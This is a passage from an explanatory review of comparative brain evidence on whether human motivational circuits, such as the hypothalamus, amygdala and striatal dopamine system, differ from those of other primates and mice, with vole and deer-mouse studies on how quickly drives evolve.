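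The brainstem figure is also a poor guide to how much the circuits for drives grew. The brainstem contains the periaqueductal grey, but much of its bulk in humans is the pons, which relays signals from the cortex to the cerebellum. The pons could have grown to serve a larger cortex while the circuits for attack or flight stayed the same size.

The ratios also don't fully match Byrnes's division between learning and steering subsystems. The cortex and cerebellum, which he counts as learning regions, grew by a factor of more than three, but the striatum, hippocampus and amygdala, which he also counts as learning regions, grew only about as much as the brainstem. If learning regions are easy to enlarge, either something limited the growth of these three or enlarging them brought less benefit.

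Dopamine neurons in the midbrain matter to motivation. *Diversity matters*, a review of these neurons, puts their number at 20,000 to 30,000 in rodents, 160,000 to 320,000 in monkeys and 400,000 to 600,000 in humans. Humans therefore have at most about four times as many as monkeys, although human cortical grey matter has 15 times the volume of a macaque's. In both monkeys and humans, more of these neurons are in the substantia nigra, best known for its role in movement, than in the ventral tegmental area, a core site of Panksepp's SEEKING system.

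None of these studies reports separate volumes for the hypothalamus, the periaqueductal grey or the amygdala in humans and chimpanzees. Blostein and colleagues left out smaller structures because their scans were too coarse to measure them reliably. The evidence that the cortex grew more than the regions around it is strong, but it comes mostly from regions that do not control drives.

### A smaller share can still be more than expected

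The regions beneath the cortex take up a smaller share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees. *The uniqueness of human vulnerability to brain aging in great ape evolution* also found low subcortical expansion when it compared chimpanzees with baboons and macaques, so the pattern is not unique to humans. We therefore need to test whether the human regions depart from the primate trend.

As a rough check, a straight line on logarithmic axes through Amano and colleagues' volumes for the macaque and the chimpanzee predicts a brainstem of about 51 cm³ for a human-sized brain, close to the actual 48.4 cm³. It predicts about 10 cm³ for the hippocampus and amygdala, but humans have 12 cm³. Two species are far too few to establish a trend, but the hippocampus and amygdala may have shrunk as a share of the brain and still be larger than expected for its size.

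Studies disagree about whether the amygdala and hippocampus are relatively large in humans. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* (Barger, Hanson and colleagues, 2014) reported that both are, whereas Amano and colleagues found that their combined share of the brain is largest in macaques. Amano and colleagues attribute the conflict to the cerebellum, which they included in brain volume and Barger and colleagues left out. But the cerebellum grew almost as much as the whole brain between chimpanzee and human, so leaving it out barely changes the comparison between those two species. A likelier explanation is that Barger and colleagues compared each region with its expected size, while Amano and colleagues measured the regions' share of the brain.

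A larger amygdala than expected would be evidence against the idea that evolution left every emotional region alone, but it would not necessarily mean that drives changed. If Byrnes is right that the amygdala learns from scratch, people may have gained a greater capacity to learn what to fear while keeping the same innate reactions.

### Is the human prefrontal cortex larger than expected?

Researchers have argued about the same distinction for much longer with the prefrontal cortex. Evolution may have scaled up an existing design if the human prefrontal cortex is the size expected for a primate brain as large as ours, but if it is larger, development must have changed in a way that favoured this region over others.

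Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, analysed five data sets and found that human frontal lobes are the expected size relative to other brain structures. The frontal lobes grew rapidly in the human lineage, but so did the rest of the brain. Their relative size changed at an unremarkable rate on the branch leading to humans, and faster on some other branches. Barton and Venditti recommend looking for the basis of human cognition in networks that span the brain.

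Gabi and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, reached a similar conclusion by counting cells. About 8% of cortical neurons were prefrontal in both humans and other primates. They argue that the absolute number of neurons distinguishes the human prefrontal cortex.

By contrast, Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, found that the prefrontal cortex grew beyond the general primate trend, first in the ancestors of great apes and again in the human lineage. Mars, Passingham and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary Specializations of Human Association Cortex*, argue more broadly that human association cortex as a whole is larger than it would be in an ape brain of the same size. Donahue and colleagues also consider the human prefrontal cortex disproportionately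 large, but acknowledge that three species are too few to test whether humans depart from a trend.

Much of this disagreement comes from where researchers draw the border, what they count and what they compare it with.

Gabi and colleagues treated all cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, as prefrontal. That border is easy to find in any primate, but by Donahue and colleagues' measurements, it misses about 26% of the prefrontal cortex as defined by its cell layers in humans and 20% in chimpanzees. The prefrontal share of cortical grey matter is 15% in humans and 14% in chimpanzees with this border, compared with 21% and 17% with the cell-layer definition.

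Placing the border further back changes the figure even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a count that puts 34% of cortical neurons in the frontal lobe and 85% of those in the prefrontal cortex, or about 29% of all cortical neurons. That count includes areas that help plan movements, which most researchers would not call prefrontal. The prefrontal share can therefore be 8% or 29%, depending on the border.

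Differences in where studies draw regional borders may also explain why they disagree about the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes and helps judge how rewarding something is. *The uniqueness of human vulnerability to brain aging in great ape evolution* reports the greatest human expansion there, but the region it measured also includes other parts of the prefrontal cortex. Amano and colleagues found that the orbitofrontal cortex grew less than the brain as a whole. Neither result is secure, because scans can lose signal in this area, as Donahue and colleagues found in their chimpanzees and macaques.

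The difference between humans and macaques also depends on whether we measure volume or count neurons. According to Donahue and colleagues' summary of figures from Gabi and colleagues, the human prefrontal region had 10% of cortical grey matter and 8% of cortical neurons, compared with averages of 7.6% and 7.35% for two macaque species. The human share is therefore about a third larger than the macaque share by volume, but only 9% larger by number of neurons.

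The reason is that neurons are further apart in the human prefrontal cortex. The space between them holds their branches, which are particularly elaborate in this region, and the contacts they make with each other. The region therefore shows a good deal of special growth if connections matter more than the number of neurons to what a region can do, but little if the number of neurons matters more. Gabi and colleagues had only one hemisphere from one brain for each of eight species, so they could not measure how much individuals vary.

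An earlier count suggests that the 8% share could be very old. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* found 7.6% of human cortical neurons in the prefrontal region and noted that the mouse's frontal association areas hold 8%. If the similarity is not a coincidence, the distribution of neurons across the cortex has hardly changed since primates and rodents diverged.

### The choice of baseline

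The choice of comparison region can reverse the result even when the border and the unit stay the same. In Donahue and colleagues' data, a line through the macaque and the chimpanzee predicts a human prefrontal cortex of about 120 cm³ when the baseline is total cortical grey matter, which is more than the actual 105 cm³. When the baseline is the primary visual cortex, the same procedure predicts about 82 cm³, and the actual volume is 28% larger. Both comparisons use the same brains, though two species are too few to establish a trend.

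Smaers and colleagues defend comparing the prefrontal cortex with areas such as the primary visual cortex because of how the brain processes information. Signals enter the cortex through the primary sensory areas, association areas combine them, and the prefrontal cortex controls what happens to the result. A prefrontal cortex that is larger relative to its sources of information might therefore have more control. Smaers and colleagues consider the rest of the cortex a poor baseline, and Donahue and colleagues add that it includes parietal and temporal association areas that also expanded. If all association cortex grew together, comparing one part with the others would hide the growth.

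The objection to comparing other regions with the primary visual cortex is that it grows slowly as brains get larger, so almost any other part of the cortex will look large beside it. Its slope against total cortical grey matter is 0.53 in Donahue and colleagues' data. In *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, Barton and Montgomery reply to Donahue and colleagues that nobody disputes the larger prefrontal share in humans, but they argue that a region may need a larger share in a larger brain just to do the same job.

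In front of the corpus callosum, humans have about six times as much white matter, the tissue made up of the fibres that connect neurons, as chimpanzees do (52.3 cm³ compared with 8.5 cm³). In the whole brain, they have 3.7 times as much. Donahue and colleagues see this as evidence that humans have much more prefrontal machinery. Barton and Montgomery point out that signals travel further in a larger brain, which may need extra white matter to keep distant regions connected and signals fast.

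Smaers and colleagues tested for a departure from the trend more directly. They allowed for the tendency of closely related species to resemble each other, then compared two descriptions of the data. In one, all primates lie on a single steep line, so the prefrontal cortex becomes steadily larger relative to the comparison region as brains grow. In the other, which fitted better, the prefrontal cortex grows in proportion to the comparison region within each group, but great apes lie on a higher line than other primates, and humans on a higher one still.

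The result was weaker with the rest of the cortex as the baseline. In the study's own data, the departure was significant for white matter (p = 0.027) but not quite for grey matter (p = 0.061). It was clearer in measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann (p = 0.007), but those cover only nine species, and the only great ape besides humans is the chimpanzee. With so few large-brained species, it is hard to tell a steep line from a series of steps.

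The case that the human prefrontal cortex departs from the primate trend is therefore reasonable but depends heavily on the baseline. The newer measurements do not settle the question, because Amano and colleagues compared shares of the brain and did not test humans against a trend across many primates. Even if Smaers and colleagues are right, most of the extra prefrontal tissue in humans came with the growth of the cortex as a whole.

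### Linked growth and mosaic evolution

The prefrontal dispute is part of a wider one about whether evolution can enlarge one part of the brain without the others. Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington argued in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995) that brain regions mostly grow together. Across 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores, total brain size predicted the sizes of the parts well. The parts that finish producing neurons late in development grew most as brains got larger.

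Longer development would enlarge late regions most because their progenitor cells double more times before they produce neurons. Suppose that the progenitor cells of an early region double ten times and those of a late region double twenty times. If development lasts a tenth longer, the early region gets one extra doubling and ends up twice as large, while the late region gets two and ends up four times as large. Selection for any ability that needed a longer period of growth could therefore enlarge the cortex most, whether or not that ability depended on the cortex.

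The cortex makes up more than 80% of brain mass in humans, compared with about 20% in shrews and rodents. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* argues that a large brain is expected to have a large share of cortex, and it calls treating the human share as a special development "human exceptionalism".

Finlay and Darlington would predict that regions that develop later grow more, but this only partly fits the human and chimpanzee measurements. Blostein and colleagues note that the caudate develops after the putamen and grew more, as predicted. But the thalamus grew at least as much as the striatum, even though the thalamus stops producing neurons around the tenth week of pregnancy and the striatum around the twenty-sixth.

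In *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals* (2000), Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued that selection can change parts of the brain separately, a pattern called mosaic evolution. They found that the neocortex is about five times as large in primates as in insectivores after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that strongly connected regions tend to change size together, independently of other regions.

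Both patterns can exist in the same data. Mammal brains vary so much in size that a fivefold departure from the trend can look small on logarithmic axes, and overall brain size can still predict most of the variation. Mosaic evolution also does not imply that the human prefrontal cortex is exceptional, since Barton himself argues that human frontal lobes follow the trend.

The cerebellum shows how connected regions might expand together across a group of animals. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* found that the parts of the cerebellum that work with association cortex expanded in primates generally. It suggests that humans may be an extreme case of scaling rules that all primates share, and that the same architecture could support unusual abilities when scaled up. The study had only one brain for most species, so it provides little evidence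 about variation within a species.

### Scaling or redesign

Growth along the primate trend would be expected if evolution scaled up one design, but it does not prove that the design stayed the same, because neurons could have made new connections without changing the size of any region. The trend may also have more than one cause. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* describes scaling both as a result of developmental constraints and as a possible sign of adaptation.

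Evolution could have produced growth beyond the trend by changing the timing of development in one region, while keeping the same types of neuron and much the same circuits. Smaers and colleagues connect this growth with slower development. In the human prefrontal cortex, genes associated with contacts between neurons are most active about five years after birth, compared with a few months in chimpanzees and macaques. Nerve fibres in the human cortex continue to gain insulation into a person's twenties.

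The two views of brain evolution differ on how to interpret hypothalamus size as evidence about motivation. If brain regions grow together, the hypothalamus would become somewhat larger in any lineage with a growing brain, so a larger human hypothalamus would not show that selection had acted on drives. If regions can evolve separately, a hypothalamus that departed from the primate trend would be a sign that selection had acted on it in particular. Testing for such a departure would require hypothalamus volumes from many primate species. Even then, researchers could miss a change like the one in hibernating ground squirrels, which lose their appetite for months without needing a hypothalamus of a different size.

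## How closely human motivational circuits match those of mice and other primates

About two-thirds of the neuron types identified in the human hypothalamus have a recognisable counterpart in the mouse. Measurements of volume could not have shown this. Tadross and colleagues, who produced the atlas of the human hypothalamus, also found that some of the matching neurons have receptors for different hormones in the two species.

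### Matching human neurons with mouse neurons

Tadross and colleagues isolated cell nuclei from the frozen tissue of eight brain donors of roughly normal weight. They sequenced the RNA in each nucleus to see which genes were active there. Published data from three more donors brought the total to 433,369 nuclei, including 166,475 from neurons.

A computer program then sorted the nuclei into clusters. The clusters vary somewhat from run to run, so the team ran the program 100 times at each level of detail and combined the results into a tree. It branches from four broad classes of cell into 452 narrow clusters, 413 of them neuronal. The team merged a cluster with its closest relative if it had fewer than 50 cells or fewer than five strong marker genes, or if more than 90% of its cells came from one donor.

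For the comparison with their earlier mouse atlas, Tadross and colleagues kept only genes that exist in both species, and trained a statistical model on 1,404 genes that varied strongly from cell to cell in both. The model placed all the neurons in one shared space, where neurons with similar gene activity lie close together. The team then correlated the average position of each human cluster with that of each mouse cluster and adjusted the result:

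r_adj = r − (r_max − r)

Here r is the correlation between two clusters, and r_max is the highest correlation between a cluster and any cluster of the other species. Two clusters could match only if r_adj was above 0.7. For example, if a human cluster correlates at 0.90 with one mouse cluster and at 0.78 with another, the adjusted values are 0.90 and 0.66, so only the first mouse cluster can match. A human cluster whose highest correlation is 0.68 has no match.

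By this rule, 131 of the 413 human clusters (32%) had no match in the mouse, and 70 of the 320 mouse clusters (22%) had none in humans. Tadross and colleagues attribute part of this to the two atlases not covering exactly the same tissue. Coverage is probably not the main reason, because the unmatched share of human clusters was about the same (30 of 91, or 33%) in a middle part of the hypothalamus that both atlases sampled well, which includes the arcuate nucleus. Some of those 30 clusters belong to a family of neurons in the dorsomedial hypothalamus that seems to be more varied in humans than in mice.

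A study that samples too few cells can also miss a cell type. AgRP neurons formed five clusters in the mouse and one in humans, but the mouse atlas contained 5,244 of these neurons and the human cluster only 373. The same problem arose in the amygdala. *Transcriptomic diversity of amygdalar subdivisions across humans and nonhuman primates* (Totty, Cervera Juanes and colleagues, 2025) reports a type of neuron that was common in the monkey samples and hardly appeared in the human ones, yet another team's human data contained it.

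Some unmatched clusters may also be artefacts of the matching rule. A cluster just below the cut-off counts as unmatched, and where matches overlapped, the team kept only the strongest, which could leave a cluster without a partner. But much of the method favours finding matches. The team excluded genes that only one species has, and trained the model for longer to draw the two species together. The 131 unmatched clusters are therefore unlikely to all be artefacts.

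Even if humans have neurons that mice lack, those neurons may not be unique to humans. Macaques might have them too, or the mouse lineage might have lost them, and comparing only two species can't distinguish these possibilities. The comparison also can't show what the neurons do, and a new cluster of neurons could serve a drive that evolved earlier.

### The same appetite pathway with different receptors

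Appetite is the best case for comparing cells with function because researchers know what happens when the circuit fails. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, which acts on two groups of neurons in the arcuate nucleus. POMC neurons produce melanocortins, which reduce eating by activating the receptor MC4R on other neurons. AgRP neurons release a peptide that blocks this effect.

Genetic damage to the leptin–melanocortin pathway causes severe obesity in humans, mice and many other vertebrates. This shared effect is much stronger evidence of a conserved function than similar gene activity would be. Up to 0.3% of people carry harmful mutations in the gene for MC4R, a receptor in this pathway, and doctors treat some rare genetic forms of obesity with setmelanotide, which activates the receptor.

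The neurons in the pathway still differ between species. The obesity drug semaglutide activates the receptor for GLP-1, a gut hormone. In mice, this receptor and the leptin receptor are on separate populations of POMC neurons, but Tadross and colleagues found both on the same population in humans. The human counterpart of the mouse neurons with the GLP-1 receptor has a calcitonin receptor instead. A single human POMC neuron might therefore combine information about meals and fat stores that reaches separate neurons in a mouse.

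Such differences matter to drug developers. Mouse POMC neurons have a receptor called BRS3, and drugs that activate it suppress appetite in mice. Researchers have tested such drugs in people with obesity, but Tadross and colleagues did not find the receptor in the corresponding human neurons. Semaglutide, by contrast, reduces body weight in both rodents and people. Experiments on mice can therefore correctly predict that a drug will reduce appetite even if the drug acts on different neurons in people.

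In both mice and humans, AgRP neurons have receptors for ghrelin and growth hormone, but only the human neurons strongly express a receptor for angiotensin II, a hormone that helps regulate blood pressure. MC4R is active in three human clusters whose mouse counterparts lack it. These results agree with the differences in receptor genes that Takács and colleagues reported for the same two groups of neurons.

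Such differences extend beyond appetite. One human cluster of vasopressin-producing neurons also expresses the gene for oxytocin and two other genes, whereas in mice these three genes mark separate cells. Vasopressin and oxytocin both appear in Panksepp's table of emotional systems.

A receptor that seems to be missing may have gone undetected. The gene for one neuropeptide Y receptor was almost absent from the human nuclei, but the team detected it easily when they measured gene activity in slices of the hypothalamus. Differences in receptor combinations are more reliable because they are based on genes that the team did detect.

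### The amygdala's inputs and outputs

The amygdala's basolateral complex, made up of the lateral, basal and accessory basal nuclei, receives sensory information and helps evaluate it as good or bad. The central nucleus turns the result into behaviour through its connections with the hypothalamus and brainstem. Small clusters of intercalated cells control the flow of signals between the basolateral complex and the central nucleus.

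The amygdala's outputs appear to have changed less than its inputs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular and cellular evolution of the amygdala across species*, analysed 203,971 nuclei from humans, macaques, mice and chickens. Among the mammals, the neurons of the central nucleus and the intercalated islands were the most alike, and chickens had similar cells. The excitatory neurons of the basolateral complex had diverged more and made up about twice as large a share of the amygdala in primates as in mice.

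This pattern fits the idea that the cortex mainly changes what triggers a drive, since the basolateral complex receives much of the cortex's information. But the medial amygdala, which Panksepp counted as a core site of RAGE, and the neighbouring cortical area also diverged strongly. One group of neurons in the basolateral complex was conserved, and it expresses an oestrogen receptor gene. In mice, neurons with this gene in the rear of the amygdala help control male aggression and mating.

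Even the central nucleus has changed somewhat. Neurons with the D2 dopamine receptor are much more common in the human amygdala than in the macaque or mouse amygdala. Yu and colleagues infer from these neurons' gene activity that they might affect behaviour, but nobody can tell from a cell count whether they make a person more or less fearful.

Totty and colleagues compared neurons from five humans, five macaques and two baboons and found 32 types, all present in all three species. When they tested how well gene activity in one species identified the same type in another, every type scored above 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match with Yu and colleagues' mouse data was much weaker, even for the inhibitory neurons that Yu and colleagues considered well conserved.

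The two teams probably reached different conclusions because they compared neurons in different ways. Totty and colleagues used the 100 genes that best distinguish each human neuron type, a demanding test for a mouse neuron. Yu and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that correspond overall. In the inhibitory neurons Yu's team studied, only 171 marker genes were common to all three mammals, while 1,008 were more active in a particular species. A type of neuron can evidently remain recognisable even when most of the genes that distinguish it change.

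Barger and colleagues measured the volumes of the nuclei. The table gives their single human amygdala beside the average of their five chimpanzees, in cubic centimetres:

| Part of the amygdala | Chimpanzee | Human | Human ÷ chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral nucleus | 0.128 | 0.551 | 4.3 |
| Basal nucleus | 0.193 | 0.452 | 2.3 |
| Accessory basal nucleus | 0.063 | 0.188 | 3.0 |
| Central nucleus | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.8 |
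| Whole amygdala | 0.601 | 2.031 | 3.4 |

The human lateral nucleus, which receives input to the amygdala, was 37% larger than Barger and colleagues predicted for an ape with human-sized cerebral hemispheres. The central nucleus, an output region, was no larger than a chimpanzee's. This contrast would be striking, but it depends on one human brain. In an older data set in the same paper, also with one brain per species, the human central and medial nuclei and their neighbours together have 3.5 times the chimpanzee volume, and the rest of the amygdala has 3.8 times. The contrast almost disappears in these data, although they group the nuclei differently and include no separate measurement of the central nucleus.

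The evidence for a change in the lateral nucleus is stronger because other kinds of measurement support it. The review *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* reports that the human lateral nucleus is enlarged in both volume and number of neurons. Yu and colleagues found many excitatory neurons in the human lateral nucleus, but few in the mouse's, with active *SATB2*, a gene typical of the neocortex's upper layers. They suggest that the growth of the neocortex may have brought more of these cells into the amygdala.

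The review suggests that a larger lateral nucleus helps people process complex social situations. This is plausible because the nucleus receives most of the amygdala's sensory information from the cortex, but measuring volumes or counting cells cannot test it.

### Connections with the frontal cortex

Similar cells could still connect to different brain regions. In *Comparing the Limbic–Frontal Connectome across the Primate Order*, Folloni, Roumazeilles and colleagues (2026) compared the fibres linking the amygdala and neighbouring regions with the frontal cortex in seven species. They used diffusion MRI, which tracks how water moves in brain tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a computer can estimate the routes of large bundles.

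The sample included 24 living people and the preserved brains of three macaques, three squirrel monkeys, three ring-tailed lemurs, a chimpanzee, a gorilla and a gibbon. In every species, two bundles of nerve fibres ran from the region of the amygdala to the frontal cortex. The amygdalofugal pathway took an inner route beneath the striatum, and the uncinate fasciculus curved round on the outer side. They merged towards the front of the brain. In the gibbon they overlapped more and merged further back, but this may be an error in the reconstruction because only one gibbon was scanned.

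A third bundle, the cingulum, differed more across species. Its reconstruction reached the cortex below the front of the corpus callosum, an area involved in mood, in macaques, apes and humans but not in lemurs or squirrel monkeys. Earlier studies that injected tracers to follow individual connections had found such fibres in squirrel monkeys. Folloni and colleagues therefore conclude that the connection is sparser in these species, not absent.

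The shared layout is good evidence that evolution kept the main routes while the frontal cortex grew, but it is weaker evidence about the circuits themselves. Diffusion MRI cannot show which way signals travel or whether a connection is direct, and Folloni and colleagues make no claims about which areas of grey matter the bundles reach. They also designed their search to reproduce tracts already known from macaques, so they might have missed an unfamiliar route in another species. Their comparison did not include mice.

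### Dopamine in the human striatum

The strongest case for a specifically human change in motivation comes from the striatum. Raghanti, Edler and colleagues compared its chemistry in humans, apes and monkeys in *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids* (2018). Humans had much more dopamine, and the balance between dopamine and acetylcholine was "essentially reversed", according to Kent State University's *Dramatic Change in Brain Chemistry May Have Initiated Human Evolution*. Scientific American reports that the samples came from individuals who had died of natural causes.

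Later work from the same research group extends the finding to two regions more directly involved in motivation. *The Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Pallidum Exhibit Greater Dopaminergic Innervation in Humans* (Hirter, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports denser dopamine fibres in both regions in humans than in great apes and monkeys. The nucleus accumbens is a core site of Panksepp's SEEKING system. However, fibre density does not show how much dopamine the fibres release, or when.

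Dopamine receptors may also have changed. Sousa, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular and Cellular Reorganization of Neural Circuits in the Human Lineage*, found that the genes for three of these receptors are less active in the human striatum than in the chimpanzee or macaque striatum. More dopamine acting on fewer receptors could have a stronger, weaker or similar effect.

Sousa and colleagues measured gene activity in 16 brain regions of six humans, five chimpanzees and five macaques. The striatum had more differences between species than any of the 11 cortical areas they sampled. This fits poorly with the idea that evolution changed the cortex and left the regions beneath it unchanged, although Byrnes counts the striatum as a learning region and would not expect innate drives to be stored there.

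Researchers counted interneurons, cells that connect only to nearby neurons, that contain an enzyme needed to make dopamine. Across 45 brains from nine primate species, humans had the most of these cells in the striatum. In the neocortex, the cells were present in humans, orangutans and all the monkeys but absent in chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas, so they did not first evolve in humans. Either an ancestor of the African apes lost the cortical cells and humans regained them, or gorillas lost them separately from chimpanzees and bonobos.

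Human neurons of this type, grown from stem cells, produced dopamine in a dish. Sousa and colleagues did not test the cells in a living brain, so the cells' effect on behaviour is unknown.

*A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids* proposes that the human profile of brain chemistry made our ancestors more sensitive to social cues and more inclined to conform and form bonds, which could have favoured monogamy and the provisioning of partners and young. It links these changes to the origin of upright walking and the reduction of the canine teeth. But the chemical data come from living species, and a trait found only in humans could have arisen at any time since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Many other human traits changed in that period, so a correlation between brain chemistry and social life in one species is weak evidence that one caused the other.

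*Hedonic eating, obesity, and addiction result from increased neuropeptide Y* (Raghanti, Miller and colleagues, 2023) measured fibres containing neuropeptide Y in the nucleus accumbens of 13 primate species. Injecting this peptide into that region makes rats prefer fat and work harder for sugar. Relative to the density of neurons, humans had about twice as much fibre as chimpanzees (534 against 245 on the study's scale) and significantly more than every other species. The human value was also higher than expected for a primate with such a large brain, though the statistical evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.05).

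Part of the difference arises because human neurons are further apart. Multiplying the average ratios by the average neuron densities gives a rough figure for fibre per unit of tissue. By that measure, humans have about 1.5 times as much as chimpanzees but less than tamarins, which are small monkeys. The claim that humans are unique therefore depends on whether fibre per neuron is the measure that matters to behaviour. The experiments on rats make it plausible that the fibre affects food preference, but the study did not compare how much humans and other primates want fat.

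### Which senses of "conserved" hold

The evidence differs for the five senses of "conserved" and for the species compared.

- **Presence:** Conserved. Humans, other primates and mice have all the main structures, and chickens have counterparts of at least two parts of the amygdala.
- **Cell types:** Partly conserved between humans and mice. In the amygdala, the match among primates is much closer. Without a similar comparison for the hypothalamus, it is unclear how many of its unmatched human clusters are specific to humans.
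- **Wiring:** The main routes between the amygdala and the frontal cortex are conserved among primates, but the density of some connections is not. The cell atlases do not test whether matching human and mouse neurons connect to the same places.
- **Function:** Conserved for appetite, where the same genetic damage causes obesity in both humans and mice. The other comparisons do not test function directly.
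- **Settings:** Probably changed. Receptors, numbers of cells and densities of fibres can all affect how strongly a drive responds, and they differ even where the structure and cell type match. None of these studies measured how hard a person and a chimpanzee would work for the same reward, so the size and even the direction of any change in motivation remain unknown.

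## How quickly evolution changes what mammals want

Researchers have studied how motivation evolves in animals that are more closely related to each other than humans are to chimpanzees, and easier to keep. Prairie voles and meadow voles have almost every circuit in common, but only prairie voles stay with one mate, so sharing a circuit does not mean sharing a motive. One species of deer mouse runs from a threat that makes its sister species freeze. Russian breeders turned fearful farm foxes into friendly ones within several generations.

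### Deer mice that flee and deer mice that freeze

The prairie deer mouse (*Peromyscus maniculatus*) lives in dense vegetation, and the oldfield mouse (*Peromyscus polionotus*) lives in open fields. Most species in their genus diverged only a few million years ago, according to The Scientist's *On a Wild Mouse Chase to Understand Parenting, Love, and Fear*.

Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, tested laboratory-born animals, which had no chance to learn from real predators. Each mouse saw a disc overhead that grew rapidly, like a diving bird. The team made the threat stronger or weaker by changing the disc's contrast with the background, and counted the mice that fled:

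| Contrast | Prairie deer mice that fled | Oldfield mice that fled |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Most mice of both species froze at the lowest contrast and fled at the highest. At the highest contrast, though, the oldfield mice started fleeing later, and 73% of those that fled had frozen first. The prairie deer mice switched from freezing to fleeing at about half the threat intensity the oldfield mice needed. A more distant relative, the white-footed mouse, also ran from the disc, so the higher threshold probably evolved in the oldfield mouse's lineage.

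A harsh rising sound made 12 of 24 prairie deer mice flee but only 1 of 19 oldfield mice, so eyesight does not explain the difference. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region that detects visual threats, also responded similarly in both species.

The species differed in the next region along the pathway, the dorsal periaqueductal grey. Activity there closely followed running speed during an escape in prairie deer mice but not in oldfield mice, even when the oldfield mice were running. When Baier and colleagues used light to activate neurons in this region, prairie deer mice tended to speed up and oldfield mice tended to slow down. When they inhibited the region, prairie deer mice fled as late as oldfield mice normally do. The mice could still flee, so another escape pathway must bypass this region.

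Panksepp counted the dorsal periaqueductal grey as a core site of FEAR, yet stimulating it has nearly opposite effects in these two sister species. Both species have similar proportions of excitatory and inhibitory neurons there, and the neurons are about equally excitable. Baier and colleagues suspect that signals from elsewhere dampen the escape neurons in oldfield mice, but have not identified those signals.

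The benefit of freezing is also a conjecture, though a reasonable one, since a running mouse is easy to see in an open field. The amount of danger it takes to make the animal run has clearly changed, but the oldfield mouse may want safety just as much as its relative does. Among the mice that fled from the full-contrast disc, 64% of oldfield mice ran into a shelter, compared with 28% of prairie deer mice.

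### Voles that stay with one mate

Voles are a better test of whether evolution can change what an animal wants. Male prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate, while meadow voles, which belong to the same genus, live alone and mate with several partners. To measure the difference, researchers house a male with a female for a day. They then tether her and an unfamiliar female in separate chambers and record how long he huddles with each over three hours. Male prairie voles usually huddle longer with their partner, whereas male meadow voles spend little time with either female.

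Both species have similar patterns of D2 dopamine receptors in the reward circuit. But in the ventral pallidum, a part of that circuit closely connected with the nucleus accumbens, prairie voles have many more V1a receptors, which respond to the hormone vasopressin. A drug that blocks these receptors there prevents male prairie voles from forming a bond.

In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles. This raised receptor levels there to about three times those of control animals, similar to the level in prairie voles. All 11 treated males then spent more time huddling with their partner than with a stranger. Of the 20 controls, which had received an irrelevant gene or an injection that missed its target, 12 did so, about as many as expected by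 chance.

The treated males spent no more time with the stranger than the controls did, so they had not become friendlier to females in general. When Lim and colleagues blocked the males' D2 receptors before pairing them again, the preference disappeared, as it does in prairie voles. The added receptors therefore seem to have worked through a reward circuit that meadow voles already had. The animals were adults, so the change did not require the brain to develop differently.

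One gene did not make meadow voles behave like prairie voles in every way, however. Prairie vole fathers also help raise their young, but the treated males did not retrieve pups any faster than the controls did, nor did they lick pups or huddle with them more. They did approach the pups sooner and stay closer to them. Only six males per group took this test, so it could have missed a modest effect.

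It is also unclear whether prairie voles evolved their bonds this way. The V1a receptor gene is more than 99% identical across vole species, but prairie voles have a longer stretch of repetitive DNA beside it. Such stretches mutate quickly, and Lim and colleagues suggested that changes in them could alter where the brain makes the receptor. According to *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, later studies gave conflicting results on how the stretch's length relates to receptor levels and behaviour. *Vasopressin Proves Es-sense-tial* notes that no one has found a V1a pattern that consistently separates monogamous mammals from others. Turner, Young and colleagues examined the same receptor in deer mice and gave their conclusion as the paper's title, *Monogamy evolves through multiple mechanisms*.

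### Prairie voles without oxytocin receptors

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) disabled the oxytocin receptor gene in prairie voles, and the animals still bonded (*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*). This was a surprise because the hormone oxytocin had seemed just as important to the bond. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens than promiscuous montane voles do, and drugs that block these receptors had prevented bonding in many experiments.

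The team made three lines of voles, each with a different mutation, and confirmed that a radioactive compound that normally attaches to the receptor did not attach in their brains. After a week with a mate, males and females of all three lines preferred their partner to a stranger. Mothers without the receptor also nursed and raised young, although fewer of their pups survived and those that did weighed less. In mice, mothers without the receptor cannot release milk, and all their pups die.

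These voles had lacked the receptor since conception, so other systems may have compensated as their brains developed. Berendzen and colleagues looked for obvious signs of this, such as more oxytocin or vasopressin, and found none. Alternatively, the drugs in the older experiments may also have affected something other than the oxytocin receptor. Larry Young, who had worked on the meadow vole experiment, said in the Science News article *Prairie voles can find partners just fine without the ‘love hormone’ oxytocin* that he did not believe this, because the drug is very selective.

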